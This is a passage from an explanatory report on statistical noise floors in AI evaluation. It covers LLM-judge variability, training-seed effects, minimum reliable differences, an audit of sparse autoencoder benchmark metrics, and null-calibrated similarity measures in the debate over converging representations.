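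Adding judge noise to prompt noise did not change these counts because variances add, not standard deviations. For a model that wins half its comparisons on 500 prompts, sampling the prompts gives a standard error of about 2.2 points. If two judge runs disagree on 4.9% of verdicts, the judge adds a standard deviation of at most about 0.7 points, which raises the total to only 2.3, so the ranking would be almost as uncertain with a perfectly consistent judge. The number of indistinguishable pairs also depends on how close the ten models are in ability, so it would differ for another group of models.

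Individual verdicts can be much less stable than the total score. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare saved answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini on 500 Arena-Hard prompts. Three runs with the same instructions at temperature zero gave GPT-4.1 mini scores of 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50 out of 100. Yet the verdict (win, tie or loss) changed on an average of 21.2% of prompts from one run to another. Between the first two runs, 56 verdicts moved in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 moved against it.

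Yorke suggests several reasons why this rate is so much higher than Ayyagari's. She chose two models close in ability, so many prompts were near-ties. Each outcome also combines two verdicts, one for each order of the answers, and even a slight preference in one order counts as a win if the other order gives a tie. Counting such cases as ties lowers the rate only to 19.3%. The judge's instructions probably matter more, since only 2.0% to 7.0% of outcomes changed on a rerun when the judge gave a verdict without writing out its reasoning.

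With the simplest of these verdict-only instructions, the judge called ties on 43.5% of prompts, compared with 18.5% under the standard instructions, and GPT-4.1 mini's score fell by 4.1 points. Yorke had no correct verdicts to compare with, so he could not tell whether the more repeatable verdicts were also more accurate.

A change in a fifth of outcomes matters a lot if developers train a model on the verdicts, but much less if they only want to know which of two models is better overall. A ranking of many models is more sensitive to this noise than a comparison of two. Under Arena-Hard's own scoring method, GPT-4.1 mini moved from 11th to 7th and back to 11th of 28 across the three runs, because several neighbouring models had similar scores.

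### Training seeds

An evaluator choosing between two finished models can ignore the training seed, because users will get those exact models. But a researcher testing which of two training datasets is better has to consider it, since another seed might reverse the result.

Training a large model many times to measure noise is usually too expensive. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested a cheaper measure, the spread of scores across the last few checkpoints, or saved copies, of a single training run. They trained 20 models with one billion parameters each, ten differing only in their initial weights and ten only in the order of the training data. Across benchmarks, the spread between checkpoints correlated strongly with the spread within each group, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order.

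Checkpoints are therefore a good way to find out which benchmarks are noisy. They are less suitable for deciding whether a particular difference could be due to the seed, because the two spreads can be highly correlated without being the same size. Checkpoint scores also contain no data noise, because they all come from the same questions.

How much noise matters depends on how much models differ. Heineman and colleagues divided the largest gap between models by the checkpoint noise, after scaling both by the average score. They then tested how often a ranking of small models, each trained on a different dataset, agreed with the ranking of larger models trained on the same datasets. Across benchmarks, the ratio explained 63% of the variation in this agreement, while neither the gap nor the noise alone was a good predictor.

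Training seeds can also cause larger differences than question sampling would explain. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. Significant differences appeared more often than expected by chance on a benchmark called nq, and less often on HellaSwag. So the standard error from one trained model may understate or overstate how much retraining would change its score.

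### The minimum reliable difference

Suppose an evaluator runs an unchanged system k times and the scores have a standard deviation of s. The evaluator then compares one score from that system with one from a new version. If nothing has changed, both scores have the same true standard deviation, σ, so the gap between them has a standard deviation of σ√2. An evaluator who knew σ could set a threshold of 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ, which only 5% of such gaps would exceed.

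But s is only an estimate of σ, so the threshold has to be higher. If the scores are normally distributed, the gap divided by s√2 follows a t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The *minimum reliable difference* is therefore

t × s × √2,

where t is the 97.5th percentile of that distribution. With five repeats, t is 2.776 and the threshold is 3.93s. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) calculates this threshold from five reruns for tests of an interpretability method. If the evaluator compares averages of m runs of each system instead of single runs, the threshold falls by a factor of √m. With m = 5 and the same estimate of s, it is 1.76s.

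The evaluator can also calculate how uncertain s is. The ratio (k − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives a 95% interval for σ:

| Repeats | Minimum reliable difference | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.0s | 0.45s to 32s |
| 3 | 6.1s | 0.52s to 6.3s |
| 5 | 3.93s | 0.60s to 2.9s |
| 10 | 3.20s | 0.69s to 1.8s |
| 20 | 2.96s | 0.76s to 1.5s |

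Two repeats are almost useless for estimating a floor this way. If two runs give nearly the same score, s will be tiny, but the true spread could be many times larger. Yorke's three scores have a standard deviation of 0.60 points, which gives a minimum reliable difference of 3.7 points, but the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.3 to 3.8 points.

The t distribution keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% on average across evaluators, but the rate can be much higher for an individual evaluator. With five repeats, one evaluator in forty will get an s that underestimates σ by a factor of at least 2.9. The threshold will then be 1.4σ or less, and at least a third of comparisons between unchanged systems will exceed it. Even when s is accurate, an evaluator will miss a true change equal to the threshold half the time, for the same reason as with Currie's detection threshold.

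Results for individual questions can give a much better estimate of a metric's variance than total scores from the same runs. Wang simulated 100 questions answered five times each, with a 50% chance of a correct answer each time. One method calculated the variance of the five total scores, and the other calculated the variance of the five answers to each question and combined these across questions. Both were right on average, but the estimates based on total scores had about 500 times the variance. Their typical error was about 70% of the true value, compared with 3% for the question-level method.

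The question-level method requires the randomness to be independent between questions. Random decoding usually meets this condition, but a training seed does not, because it can make a model better or worse on many questions at once. An overloaded server would also violate it if many tasks timed out together. In these cases the evaluator has to use the spread of total scores instead, which requires more repeats. Ayyagari also warns that five reruns are too few to learn much about any single item. If a judge never prefers a model's answer in five runs, it could still prefer it up to 43% of the time, according to the Wilson interval.

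### A floor measured on unrepresentative cases

A repeat floor can also be wrong because the evaluator measured it on the wrong cases. *SPRING-5* (Huang, 2026) describes an example from a benchmark of methods that rewrite documentation for software tools. Language-model agents read the documentation to learn how to call a tool. The benchmark has 344 tasks and 20 tools, each with a planted defect in its documentation.

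The benchmark counts the tool calls used to reach a correct answer and counts a wrong answer as 25 calls, the full budget. A correct answer usually takes one or two calls, so one extra mistake can greatly increase a tool's call count. Huang uses a conventional threshold under which a rewrite wins if it reduces the count to below 0.90 of the original. To interpret the number of wins, Huang needed to know how often a text would meet this threshold when compared with itself.

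The experiments already contained some suitable cases. When a method left a tool's documentation unchanged, any difference in cost had to be noise. Huang first estimated the floor from these cases, then measured it directly by comparing separate groups of runs that all used the original documentation. The results for two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 luna and the stronger GPT-5.6 sol, were:

| Model | Estimate | Tools included | False wins | 95% range of cost ratios |
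|---|---|---|---|---|
| luna | Unchanged cases | 20 of 20 | 11.7% | 0.625 to 1.339 |
| luna | Direct | 20 of 20 | 11.9% | 0.642 to 1.557 |
| sol | Unchanged cases | 11 of 20 | 0.0% | 0.921 to 1.171 |
| sol | Direct | 20 of 20 | 9.2% | 0.712 to 1.405 |

For sol, noise appeared never to produce a win when estimated from unchanged cases, but it produced one in about one in eleven comparisons when measured directly. Methods tend to rewrite a tool's documentation when something stands out, such as an error or a repeated call, and Huang argues that this is more likely with tools whose results vary a lot. The methods therefore edited the documentation of the noisy tools, so the unchanged cases were mostly tools with little noise.

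The data support this explanation. The 11 tools that contributed unchanged cases had an average standard deviation of 0.026 between runs, compared with 0.134 for the other nine. Combining the variances gives roughly 0.09 for all 20 tools, about 3.5 times the figure for the 11. With luna, every tool went unedited at least once, and the two estimates of false wins almost agreed.

The fivefold difference in standard deviation between the two groups of tools is more convincing evidence of bias than the 0.0% figure, which comes from only 24 comparisons. If the true rate were 9.2% and the comparisons were independent, there would still be no false wins about 10% of the time. The direct estimate is also less precise than its 13,122 comparisons suggest, because they regroup the same 180 runs in different ways.

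Because of this error, Huang at first wrongly concluded that the size of the noise depended strongly on the model, since the range of cost ratios for sol seemed less than half as wide as for luna. Direct measurement showed that the two ranges largely overlap. Huang now recommends measuring the noise floor directly from repeated runs with fixed documentation. Anyone who relies on unchanged cases should also report how many tools those cases cover. Here, reporting that they covered 11 of 20 tools would have shown readers that the estimate left out almost half the benchmark.

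## A complete audit: the benchmarks for sparse autoencoders

As a language model reads a text, it represents each word as a long list of numbers, its *activations*. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to split these activations into meaningful parts. Its encoder calculates the strengths of thousands of *latents*, nearly all of which are zero for any one word. Its decoder gives each latent a direction in the space of activations and adds up the active directions, weighted by strength, to reconstruct the activations. Developers train both halves to reconstruct accurately with few active latents. They hope each latent will then match one *feature* the language model uses, such as "this text is in French". But nobody has a list of the features a real language model uses, so there is no ground truth to compare the latents with.

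Researchers therefore judge sparse autoencoders by indirect metrics. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combined eight of them and has become the standard benchmark. David Chanin, a *SAEBench* co-author, audited six of its metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026). He repeated the evaluations on unchanged autoencoders, tested three of the metrics on a synthetic model with known features, and tracked the scores during training. He concluded that researchers should stop using two of the six.

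### What the metrics measure

*Sparse probing* picks the few latents that best separate two kinds of text and trains a simple classifier on only those. The original version uses 5 datasets, and a newer version, sae-probes, uses 113. In *autointerp*, one language model describes what activates a latent, and another uses the description to predict which texts will activate it. *RAVEL* edits latents to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and checks whether related facts, such as the language people speak there, stay the same.

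*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced the two metrics that Chanin rejects. Both test whether a few latents contain everything the autoencoder represents about a concept. The evaluator finds the N latents most closely related to the concept, sets them to zero, and measures the effect on classifiers.

- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) uses one classifier for each of several related classes, such as professions. The evaluator removes the latents for one profession. The score is the drop in that classifier's accuracy minus the average drop for the others. If the nurse classifier loses 10 percentage points and the others lose 2, TPP is 0.08.
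- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a classifier that learned to tell professors from nurses on data in which every professor was male and every nurse female. The evaluator removes the latents for gender and tests the classifier on balanced data. The score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, and a classifier trained on balanced data reaches 90%, SCR is 0.5.

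### Five runs on the same autoencoder

Chanin ran each evaluation five times, with different random seeds, on one autoencoder with about 65,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. With five runs, the minimum reliable difference is 3.93 times the standard deviation, as derived in the previous section.

| Metric | Average | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
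| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

TPP with 10 latents is mostly noise because removing 10 of 65,000 latents has so little effect. The target classifier loses only 2.5 points more than the others, while chance variation between runs has a standard deviation of 1.0 point. The minimum reliable difference is larger than the score, so one run could not reliably distinguish this autoencoder from one that scored zero. With 500 latents, the average score rises to 34.5 points and the standard deviation is still 1.0 point.

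These thresholds may not apply to other autoencoders. Chanin repeated the exercise on three more and says the standard deviation varied by up to about a factor of two, but his tables show much larger differences for some metrics. For SCR with 500 latents, the standard deviation was 0.007 on an autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.060 on one for GPT-2 small. The minimum reliable difference for the GPT-2 small autoencoder is about 0.24, which is more than the average score of 0.22. Some of this variation must be chance, since each figure comes from only five runs. Averaging several runs also helps less than the audit suggests. Chanin gives a threshold of about 1.6 standard deviations for averages of three runs, but his formula gives 2.3.

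### A synthetic model with 16,384 features

To find out whether the scores reflect quality, Chanin used a synthetic model he had built with Adrià Garriga-Alonso. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) replaces the language model with a program that produces activations from 16,384 planted features, each with a fixed direction in a 768-dimensional space. For every sample, the program chooses which features are active (34 on average), draws a strength for each, and adds up their directions.

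The program imitates several properties that researchers expect of real features. The most common feature is active in up to 40% of samples and the rarest in about one in 2,000. Two-thirds of the features are arranged in hierarchies, where a child such as "golden retriever" can be active only when its parent "dog" is, and siblings are never active together. The features also far outnumber the dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. The cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour is typically about 0.15, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction.

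Because the true directions are known, we can measure how well an autoencoder recovers them. The main measure pairs each latent with a different true feature, choosing the pairs that agree best, and averages their cosine similarities. A perfect autoencoder scores 1, while one with random directions would still score about 0.15, because each latent can be matched with any of thousands of features. A second measure, F1, checks whether each latent is active at the same times as its feature. The best autoencoder that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained had an F1 of 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the true labels reached 0.97 for the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contain enough information to do better.

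The synthetic model also shows that accurate reconstruction is poor evidence of quality. The matching pursuit design reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features badly. As the feature directions overlapped more, it reconstructed the activations better and recovered the features less well.

### Which scores follow the true quality

Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on this model, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Each had 4,096 latents, so he assumed it would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. He added three degraded controls, two with random weights and one with its decoder directions shuffled. He also built an oracle whose latents are exactly the 4,096 most common features at their true strengths.

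He then rebuilt the benchmark tasks from planted features. A sparse probing task might involve detecting whether feature 1,347 is active, and a TPP task might use four siblings from one family tree. Some tasks used features outside the 4,096 most common as negative controls. The autoencoders have no room for latents dedicated to these features, so a good metric should not reward them on these tasks. The table shows rank correlations between the scores of the 35 trained autoencoders and their true quality, measured by the similarity of directions. The small, medium and large settings are 1, 4 and 16 latents for sparse probing and 10, 100 and 500 for the other two metrics.

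| Metric and features | Small setting | Medium setting | Large setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, common features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, negative control | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP, common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, negative control | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR, common features | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

If a metric were unrelated to quality, its rank correlation with quality across 35 independent autoencoders would have a standard deviation of about 0.17, so values within about 0.34 of zero are weak evidence of any relationship. Sparse probing does well by this standard, since it correlates with quality on the common features but not on the negative controls. Its correlation drops at 16 latents because nearly every trained autoencoder scores above 99% accuracy, although their true quality ranges from 0.56 to 0.79.

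TPP with 10 latents is unrelated to true quality. With more latents, it correlates moderately with quality, but the correlation is even higher for features that the autoencoders supposedly did not learn. Chanin suggests that TPP partly measures how latents mix common and rare features.

SCR with 10 latents scores the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders, though its results otherwise look respectable. With 500 latents, SCR tends to rank better autoencoders lower. A possible reason is that a good autoencoder needs very few latents for one concept. The oracle has exactly one latent for each feature, so removing ten latents to erase one feature also removes nine others, some of which the classifier may need. Removing 500 would do far more damage. An autoencoder that spreads the concept over many latents would lose less.

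The number of latents also affects how bad the result looks. Chanin treats 10 as the standard setting for both metrics, while Karvonen and colleagues' *SAEBench* mainly presents results for 20. At 20, SCR still correlates positively with true quality, so the reversal mostly affects settings that the benchmark reports but does not emphasise. The oracle's low score is harder to discount because it occurs at 10.

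### SCR on other synthetic models

Chanin also trained new autoencoders on three variants of the synthetic model. The table compares SCR using 10 latents and sparse probing using 16, again by their rank correlation with true quality among trained autoencoders.

| Synthetic model | Trained autoencoders | SCR | Sparse probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Strengths vary 2.5 times as much | 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
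| Features active half as often | 5 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Features active 1.5 times as often | 5 | −0.10 | 1.00 |

Chanin argues that SCR's range, from 0.90 to −0.10, is too wide to be noise from the choice of tasks, and he counts it among the main reasons to avoid the metric. But each variant has only five trained autoencoders. A rank correlation between two unrelated lists of five has a standard deviation of 0.5, so these values could plausibly come from similar underlying relationships. Sparse probing varies just as widely, from 0.00 to 1.00, but Chanin attributes its 0.00 to an irregular relationship between sparsity and true quality on that variant and does not count it as a failure. The same caution should apply to SCR. The reversal with 500 latents is much stronger evidence because it comes from 35 autoencoders and three sets of tasks.

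### Scores during training

The third test used real language-model activations. Chanin trained four very different autoencoders, each on 1.5 billion *tokens* (words or word fragments), and evaluated them at 28 checkpoints. A quality metric should generally rise during training. TPP with 50 or more latents fell for all four autoencoders. SCR with 50 or more latents also fell, and with 10 latents it fell for two of the four, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

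This finding is probably compatible with Karvonen and colleagues' 2024 paper, although the two seem to conflict. That paper introduced both metrics and found that they rose on average during training, which lasted about 200 million tokens. SCR had reached 85% of its final value after the first tenth. Chanin discarded the first 100 million tokens before calculating his trends, so he may have measured a slow decline that follows a rapid rise. He writes that the decline implies an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one, but he left the untrained checkpoint out of the analysis. His data support the narrower criticism that these scores can favour a briefly trained autoencoder over one trained for longer.

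Developers usually want to compare similar designs, so Chanin trained four variants of one design, Matryoshka, in which nested groups of latents each learn to reconstruct the activations on their own. The variants differed in one setting, and he trained each with three random seeds. For 34 measures, he calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the variant and how much from the seed or the checkpoint. The variant accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven measures. Four of these were basic measures such as reconstruction error, and the others were RAVEL and two settings of sae-probes.

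The exact list of seven depends on the test. Chanin chose the 20% threshold by simulating independent random scores, but the nine checkpoints he used from each run share a training seed, so they are not independent. Treating them as independent makes the null floor too low. An ordinary analysis of variance would compare the differences between variants with the differences between seeds. Judging by the published figures, RAVEL would then fail at the 5% level and some other measures, including TPP with two latents, would pass. There is also no ground truth about which variants are better, so a metric that fails to separate the four may be correct, because they may be equally good.

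### What each test catches

The table lists the results of the three tests. The final column shows how much of the variation among similar autoencoders came from the variant.

| Metric | Spread over five runs, as a share of the average | Rank correlation with true quality | Trend during training | Variation due to variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 1.2% | 0.70 | Rises | 5% |
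| TPP, 10 latents | 39% | −0.03 | Rises | 10% |
| TPP, 500 latents | 2.8% | 0.60 | Falls | 5% |
| SCR, 10 latents | 4.4% | 0.65 | Falls for two of four | 9% |
| SCR, 500 latents | 6.2% | −0.64 | Falls | 5% |
| RAVEL | 0.2% | Not testable | Rises | 25% |

TPP with 500 latents is repeatable and follows true quality on the common features, so the decline in its score during training is the clearest warning. TPP with 10 latents passes the training test even though its individual scores are too noisy to use, because a trend can still emerge over many checkpoints. Repeated runs reveal that noise, but a known answer is needed to discover that SCR with 500 latents ranks autoencoders in nearly the reverse of the correct order.

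Sparse probing with one latent passes all these checks, yet 71% of its variation among the Matryoshka autoencoders came from the training seed, and a different autoencoder scored best under each of the three seeds. Rerunning the evaluation on one trained autoencoder could not have revealed this variation. The synthetic model cannot test RAVEL or autointerp because they need real language.

### Comparison with random baselines

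In a separate study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with one part kept random, to see how they would score. In the first baseline, the decoder's directions stay fixed at random values. In the second, called soft-frozen, each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the third, the encoder's directions stay fixed at random values. The table shows averages over three seeds for one common design, with RAVEL as the measure of editing.

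| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Sparse probing, 1 latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but for each metric they use whichever baseline does best on it. The frozen decoder comes close to the trained autoencoder on sparse probing but is far behind on RAVEL, and the reverse is true of the soft-frozen decoder. Across two language models and two designs, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With three seeds each, the other comparisons may have lacked the power to detect a difference.

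The soft-frozen baseline is also much less random than its name suggests. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular feature. A latent that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still turn until its similarity with that feature is about 0.6, which leaves it considerable room to learn. Even so, the gaps are small for systems with one part frozen, and a sparse probing score of 0.69 would be weak evidence on its own that the decoder had learned anything.

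A raw RAVEL score can be misleading. On Llama 3 8B, a baseline autoencoder with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and left sparse probing at the chance level of 0.50. It still scored 0.485 on RAVEL, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. The RAVEL score averages whether an edit changes the intended fact and whether it leaves the others alone. An edit that does nothing fails the first test and passes the second, so it gets about half marks.

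Chanin ran stricter controls on another autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. An autoencoder with entirely random weights, adjusted to have the same number of active latents, scored well below the trained one on most metrics. But on sparse probing with five latents it scored 0.744, against 0.858 for the trained one. A baseline of 0.5 would therefore make the random autoencoder seem to have learned a great deal.

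Shuffling the decoder's directions hardly changed the scores on sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerp, because these metrics use only the encoder. SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero, and RAVEL also fell sharply. So the probing metrics Chanin recommends cannot detect a ruined decoder, but one of the metrics he rejects can. TPP fell too, from 0.046 to 0.004, but the first figure has a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs, so the drop is less certain than he suggests.

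Korznikov and colleagues also ran their own synthetic test, with 3,200 features in only 100 dimensions. When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. On real activations, though, frozen versions of TopK were about as competitive as frozen versions of the other designs. When Korznikov and colleagues tried SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka recovered the features worst of the four, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found it the best of their five designs on the same synthetic model. The two groups used different training settings and measures of recovery, so a design's rank on synthetic data evidently depends on such details.

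### Limits and later work

Chanin acknowledges that his training tests used only Gemma 2 2B, and that the four very different autoencoders had one training seed each. He trained each Matryoshka variant with three seeds, the minimum for separating the sources of variation, and those runs may have been too short to converge. The synthetic results come from one family of models, with a single set of tasks for each variant. He also left out some of the benchmark's metrics, including one for removing dangerous knowledge. Even a metric that passes every test could be biased on real language models in ways that nobody can measure without ground truth.

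The benchmark's other authors do not appear to have published a reply, but Karvonen and colleagues had already warned in *SAEBench* that some of their metrics were noisy. Their best-known finding was that Matryoshka autoencoders separate concepts unusually well. The audit's rejection of TPP and SCR weakens the evidence for that finding, but Matryoshka autoencoders also did best on sparse probing, RAVEL and a test for latents that miss some cases of their concept.

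Some later work also reports noise floors. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every score for agreement between training seeds with the score for random directions. When computing power was limited, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between two seeds' directions was still within 1.5% of the random value. But the metrics that the audit rejected are still in use. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which appeared five months after the audit, reports TPP with 20 latents. On the autoencoder that Chanin tested most closely, the minimum reliable difference at that setting was about 0.063, which is larger than the average score of 0.045.

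## Reading a reported value against its floor

Suppose a metric that runs from 0 to 1 gives a reading of 0.62. It averages 0.50 on null systems, with a standard deviation of 0.05. An evaluator can account for this floor in four ways, which give very different numbers.

| Treatment | Result | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average null reading | 0.12, or 0.24 of the remaining range | Estimating the size of an effect |
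| Accept only values above a threshold | Accepted, because 0.62 is above 0.58 | Deciding whether there is any effect |
| Divide the excess by the null spread | 2.4 standard deviations | Comparing the strength of evidence |
| Switch to an unbiased metric | A new reading with an average null value of zero | Estimating size, given enough data |

### Choosing a treatment

The rescaled value of 0.24 is (0.62 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50). It equals the true value, on average, if

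reading = floor + (1 − floor) × true value.

This holds for a model that answers yes-or-no questions and guesses whenever it does not know. Such a model scores 62% if it knows 24% of the answers. The same holds approximately for CKA, the similarity measure from the earlier section on null floors, when both networks have the same effective dimension. If their effective dimensions are very different, the rescaled value is too low.

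For other metrics, such as a calibration error computed as the square root of an average squared gap, signal and noise add as squares. With a reported value of 0.62 and a floor of 0.50, the signal would then be √(0.62² − 0.50²) = 0.37. Subtracting the floor directly would give 0.12, only about a third of the signal. A recovery test at several true values shows which relation holds.

A threshold suits a yes-or-no decision. If null readings are normally distributed, 5% of them exceed the example's threshold of 0.58. A threshold is less useful for measuring size, because two nearly equal readings can be treated very differently if one falls just above it and the other just below. Gröger and colleagues combine a threshold with rescaling: they subtract the threshold instead of the average null reading and set negative results to zero. Their formula gives 0.09 for the example, while subtracting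 the average gives 0.24, so two papers could report different values for the same data. The two values get closer as the spread of null readings shrinks.

Dividing by the null spread makes metrics with different scales comparable, but the result also depends on the amount of data. With four times as much data, the null spread typically halves, and the same excess of 0.12 becomes 4.8 standard deviations. Gröger and colleagues found that dividing by the spread can distort results when the null readings are skewed, as they are for CKA with wide networks. Subtraction and thresholding both brought the null systems' scores back to about zero.

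An unbiased metric removes the need to work out how the floor and the signal combine. Debiased CKA is one example, and Gröger and colleagues' calibrated scores closely matched it on synthetic data. But an unbiased metric can be noisier than the one it replaces, as rankECE was, and its values still need to be reported with their spread under the null.

### Four ways to misread a value

A trend in the readings may come from a trend in the floor. Suppose three pairs of networks all have a true CKA of 0.24, and each pair is compared on 1,000 inputs. The reading is about 0.39 for networks with 250 independent features each, 0.62 for those with 1,000 and 0.85 for those with 4,000. Gröger and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of inputs, the reading approaches 1 as such networks get wider, whatever the true value. Sample size can also create a trend if newer systems are tested on more data.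 The remedy is to measure the floor at every point on the graph.

The best of many readings has a higher floor than a single one. The largest of 32 independent, normally distributed null readings averages about 2.1 standard deviations above their mean, which is 0.60 in the example. At least one of the 32 will reach 0.62 about 23% of the time, so a reading of 0.62 that would be significant on its own is not significant as the best of 32 prompts, layers or checkpoints. The 5% threshold for the best of 32 is 0.65. If the readings are correlated, repeating the whole selection on null systems gives the correct threshold. Another option is to select the best prompt, layer or checkpoint on half the data and measure it on the other half.

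A reading below the threshold does not show that the effect is absent. By Currie's rule, the metric in the example reliably detects only effects that raise the average to at least 0.66, about a third of the way through the remaining range, so an evaluator who gets 0.56 has not ruled out a moderate effect. Gröger and colleagues' formula turns such readings into zeros, which makes that possibility easy to forget.

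Finally, a very high reading from a noisy test is probably too high, even if the metric has no bias. Systems that come out on top tend to be both good and lucky. If the true values in a group of comparable systems have variance V, and true values and noise are both roughly normal, the best estimate for one system is

group average + (reading − group average) × V / (V + noise variance).

When V equals the noise variance, the estimate is halfway between the reported score and the average. Suppose a group of models averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points in true accuracy. A 200-question test adds a standard error of 3.2 points, so a model that scores 78% probably has a true accuracy of about 74%. Another model scores 76% on 2,000 questions. Its noise variance is a tenth as large, so its estimate is 75.5%, and it is probably the better model despite its lower score.

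V is usually unknown, but the evaluator can estimate it by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the readings. The adjustment that uses V, called *shrinkage*, moves readings towards the average of real systems, not towards the null floor. If the metric is biased, the evaluator needs to correct the bias first.

### Do neural networks converge?

All of these problems except shrinkage have come up in a dispute about whether neural networks grow more alike as they improve. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that they do, claiming that vision models and language models measure the distances between data points in increasingly similar ways as they get larger. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that the two kinds of model align because they are "both shadows of the same world".

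To test this, the researchers gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the matching captions to language models. Neighbour overlap, here the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that the two models had in common, was higher for better language models. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original paper found only a weak trend with CKA. The main evidence for the claim about distances therefore came from neighbours.

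Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison in February 2026 with 204 pairs of models. For each metric, they did the following:

1. Take the highest similarity over all pairs of layers.
2. Shuffle the items for one model up to 500 times, using the same new order in all its layers, and take the highest value each time.
3. Set a threshold at the 95th percentile of these highest values, counting the real one among them.
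4. Subtract the threshold from the real value, divide by one minus the threshold, and replace a negative result with zero.
5. Correlate the results with the performance of the language models.

Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest result works less well. In simulations of unrelated models with 2 to 128 layers, scores calibrated this way still rose with depth. The table shows how strongly each metric tracked language-model performance before and after calibration.

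| Metric | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on local neighbourhoods but not on global structure. Neighbour overlap kept its trend because its floor is tiny. The case against global convergence is less clear, because a correlation of 0.45 is not obviously zero, and with only 12 language models among the 204 pairs, it is weak evidence either way. Network width cannot explain why debiased CKA lost its trend, since its average null value is about zero at any width. The trend must have disappeared because of the correction for choosing the best layers.

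All 204 pairs were significantly more similar than chance on both kinds of metric, so the dispute is about the trend. The exception was a version of CKA that Gröger and colleagues made sensitive only to the exact distances between very close items. Its raw scores were near 1.0, but most pairs were indistinguishable from chance. Items had similar neighbours across models, but the distances to those neighbours did not match.

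In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues offered a different interpretation in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters. They therefore designed a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they built a *minimum spanning tree*, the network with the smallest total length that connects all the items. They then counted the links that the two models' trees shared. After the same calibration, this overlap also generally rose with model size.

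They next gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed between the models. At a moderate setting, where a 10% difference in length cuts a link's weight to about 0.39, the local score fell to 39% of its original value and the global score to 35%. At a setting ten times stricter, both fell to about 6%. You and colleagues acknowledge that some decline was inevitable, because the weights can only lower the score. The trend with model size also flattened, which is better evidence for their conclusion that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

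But the tree measure may not capture much global structure. Shi and colleagues pointed out in October that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of the links the models shared, so the tree measure mostly repeated neighbour overlap with a single neighbour. The models shared more of the other links than chance would produce, but Shi and colleagues did not establish that the number of these shared links grows with model size.

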